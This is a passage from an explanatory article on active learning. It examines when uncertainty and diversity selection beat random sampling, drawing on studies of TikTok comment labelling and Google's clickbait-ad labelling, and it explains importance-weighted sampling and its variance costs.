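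Results also depended on the software. Two implementations of the QUIRE rule produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%. For two implementations of random selection, the correlation was 78.5%, which suggests how much results can vary by chance. Any setting that crashed or took more than five minutes per round scored zero, which lowered the rank of slow rules. But the time limit removed only 1.6% of settings, so it can't explain why most rules failed to beat random selection.

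The grid used small models and datasets of at most 20,000 examples. It therefore doesn't settle how selection works with large pretrained networks.

### When the pool has already done the selecting

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested four selection rules (entropy, BALD, Coreset and BADGE) on German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. They started with 30 labels and used each rule to choose another 500 comments from a pool of 3,800. None of the rules reliably beat random selection. Entropy came closest. With human labels, its score averaged over the rounds was 0.658, against 0.647 for random selection.

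The likely reason is that a language model had already filtered the 278,000 comments down to about 26,000 on immigration. The researchers had also sampled the pool to include more hostile comments. Randomly chosen comments from such a pool include plenty of useful examples. Selection might help more in an unfiltered pool, where it would first have to find the relevant comments.

Another alternative is to use cheap labels from a language model. The 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole filtered collection for $28. Each GPT-5.2 label cost a tenth of a cent, so careful selection saves very little money. One classifier trained on the GPT-5.2 labels scored 0.771 (out of 1), compared with 0.703 for the same classifier trained on human labels chosen by entropy.

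However, classifiers trained on labels from language models made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on the full set of human labels. If a developer later had people check the least confident predictions first, those errors would be among the last to be checked.

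Selection also matters less when the labelling budget is large. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), selection helped most with 150 labelled documents, and random sampling often caught up as the budget grew towards 2,000. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) simulated a factory engineer who corrects a fault detector's mistakes. Reviewing the most uncertain images first was no better than random order, partly because the engineer reached all the mistakes either way.

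### Google's 500 labels against 100,000

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they trained language models to recognise unsafe ads, such as clickbait, for Google's advertising business. An initial model labels a large collection of ads as "clickbait" or "benign", and the method clusters the ads with each label separately. Where clickbait and benign clusters overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts to label. Some of the experts' labels go into training and the rest into testing, and the process repeats for five or six rounds.

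They compared the resulting models with models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with experts beyond chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model size and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
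| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a few hundred labels, and the smaller one did about as well as before. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

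The experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them. Experts agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.8, but with the crowd at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. No model was trained on expert labels for randomly chosen ads, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from selection. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably, which suggests that label quality accounted for much of the gain.

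Abbas and colleagues ran the kind of control missing here. When they gave their fault detector the same labels during initial training instead of as later corrections, the gain was the same, so the benefit came from the labels rather than the correction procedure.

Selection probably helped Google find positive examples. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain at most four or five. About 40% of the selected ads were positive, or about 180 out of 450. Experts would have to label at least 18,000 random ads to find that many. But a much simpler rule, such as sending experts a random sample of the ads that the initial model flags, might also have found enough.

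The test favours the selected labels as well, because the test ads came from the same selection process. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) shows in a simulation that testing near the decision boundary makes a classifier look much worse than it is on ordinary data. The kappa scores are also hard to apply to ordinary traffic, because kappa depends on how common each label is. If a model and an expert agree on 90% of ads, kappa is 0.79 when each labels 40% of the ads "clickbait", but slightly below zero when each labels only 5% "clickbait", because they would then agree on 90.5% by chance.

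### A missed cluster

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 comments in a pool are abusive messages in slang that the first model can't interpret. The model trains on 30 randomly chosen comments and their labels. There is a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) that none of the 30 comes from the slang group. In that case, the model may label all 300 "harmless" with 98% confidence. Another 2,000 comments have confidence scores below 70%.

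If the learner requests labels for the 500 comments with the lowest confidence, all of them come from those 2,000 comments. The model gets better at close cases, but it still misses all the slang and is wrong on at least 3% of the pool. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 slang comments, and almost certainly at least one.

*D-CALM* (2023) describes this problem and notes that large batches can make it worse, since the learner requests many labels before it can use any of them to correct its model. The paper proposes dividing the pool into clusters and requesting labels in each one. Dasgupta discusses the ideal case for such methods, in which five clean clusters need only five labels, but real clusters rarely match the classes so neatly.

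A simpler protection is to randomly choose some of the comments to be labeled. In the example, if 100 of the 500 labeled comments were chosen this way, there would be a 95% chance of including at least one slang comment. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) suggests such a mixture, or a larger starting set, when the first model is too weak to guide the search.

Uncertainty sampling doesn't always distort the labelled set. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) found no bias towards particular classes in the final sets that entropy sampling chose for text classifiers. But a set with the right balance of "abusive" and "harmless" comments can still contain no slang.

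### Other ways to lose to random sampling

Some uncertain examples have no clear answer. In the TikTok data, one comment praised accepting people as they are, then added *Leitkultur*, a term for the idea that immigrants should adopt the majority's culture, and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The sarcasm could be aimed at either view. A label for such a comment costs as much as any other but helps little in classifying the rest, so some methods let the learner abstain. Diversity rules have a similar problem with outliers. Coreset, for example, tends to select corrupted or irrelevant images because they are far from every labelled example.

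Batches can also be redundant. If the 50 comments the model is least confident about are copies of one message, labeling all 50 provides no more information than labeling one. BADGE avoids this by selecting examples that differ from one another. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses a subset that is both diverse and useful by a given measure. GIST guarantees the quality of the subset by that measure, but not the accuracy of a model trained on it.

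Labels chosen for one model may work poorly for another. Labels chosen for a linear classifier are close to its straight boundary, and a decision tree trained on them may have none near the boundaries it needs. The comparisons chosen for one copy of Gemma-2B were also a poor choice for another copy. But in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), the gains carried over to several small image networks. The paper attributes this to good provisional labels from a large pretrained model.

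### Choosing at random, with weights

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give a remedy with a guarantee, using the same kind of weighting as Active Cover. The learner requests each label with a probability p, which is higher for more informative examples, and gives the labelled example a weight of 1/p. The estimated loss of a model h after T examples is

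L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · loss(h(xₜ), yₜ)

where Qₜ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 if it didn't. The weights keep this estimate correct on average for ordinary data, however uneven the choice of labels.

In the slang example, the learner could request labels with p = 20% for the 2,000 uncertain comments and p = 1.25% for the other 8,000. It would request about 500 labels, 400 from the first group and 100 from the second. About four of these would be for slang comments. Each would count 80 times, so together they would have about the same weight as the 300 slang comments they represent. The chance of missing the slang entirely is about 2%.

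### The cost in variance

Large weights make the estimates noisy. In the example, the slang adds 3 percentage points to the model's error rate. The weighted labels estimate this part with a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with about 0.75 for 500 random labels. The weighted sample is more precise on the uncertain comments, where it has four times as many labels. If the model is wrong on 800 of them, the standard error for this part is 0.6 points with the weighted sample and 1.2 with the random one. For the total error rate of 11%, the weighted estimate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points compared with 1.4 for the random sample.

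Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a general bound that depends on p_min, the lowest probability with which the learner requests a label. The learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many examples as passive learning, which in the worst case is 200 times as many for p_min = 10% and 12,800 times as many for 1.25%. The average squared loss of a weighted example is at most 1/p_min times that of an unweighted one, or 10 and 80 times for the same two probabilities. With a probability close to zero, the added noise can outweigh the savings in labels, and a probability of exactly zero removes the guarantee. Google's method never sends most ads to experts, so no weighting could turn its test scores into an estimate for ordinary traffic.

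A better way of setting p needs no fixed minimum. Like A², the learner keeps every candidate that is not clearly worse than the best. For each example, it sets p to the largest possible difference in loss between any two of these candidates. Where they nearly agree, p is small and the weight 1/p is large, but the weight multiplies a difference of at most p, so no single example can change the comparison between two candidates by more than 1.

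With this choice, the learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than passive learning to reach the same accuracy, and it requests labels for only some of them. If the loss counts mistakes, p is 1 where the candidates disagree and 0 elsewhere, which is the same as disagreement sampling. With other losses, such as logistic loss, p can fall between 0 and 1. When the best candidate has almost no loss and the disagreement coefficient is small, the number of labels grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples.

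In an experiment on handwritten 3s and 5s, a linear classifier trained this way used fewer than a third of the 2,000 labels and did about as well as one trained on all of them. A version that needed less computation trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then raised p where the trees disagreed and kept it at 10% or higher everywhere. It matched passive learning using 65.6% of the labels.

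For neural networks flexible enough to fit any labels, the guarantee is of little use, because the probability p of requesting a label is always 1 and the learner requests every label, as CAL would. A committee of networks gives more useful probabilities, and setting a minimum p keeps the estimates correct on average. But a network that fits all its training labels exactly has almost no loss however those labels are weighted, so the weights may hardly change what it learns. The weights are still useful on labels held out from training, because they correct the estimate of how often the network is wrong in ordinary use.
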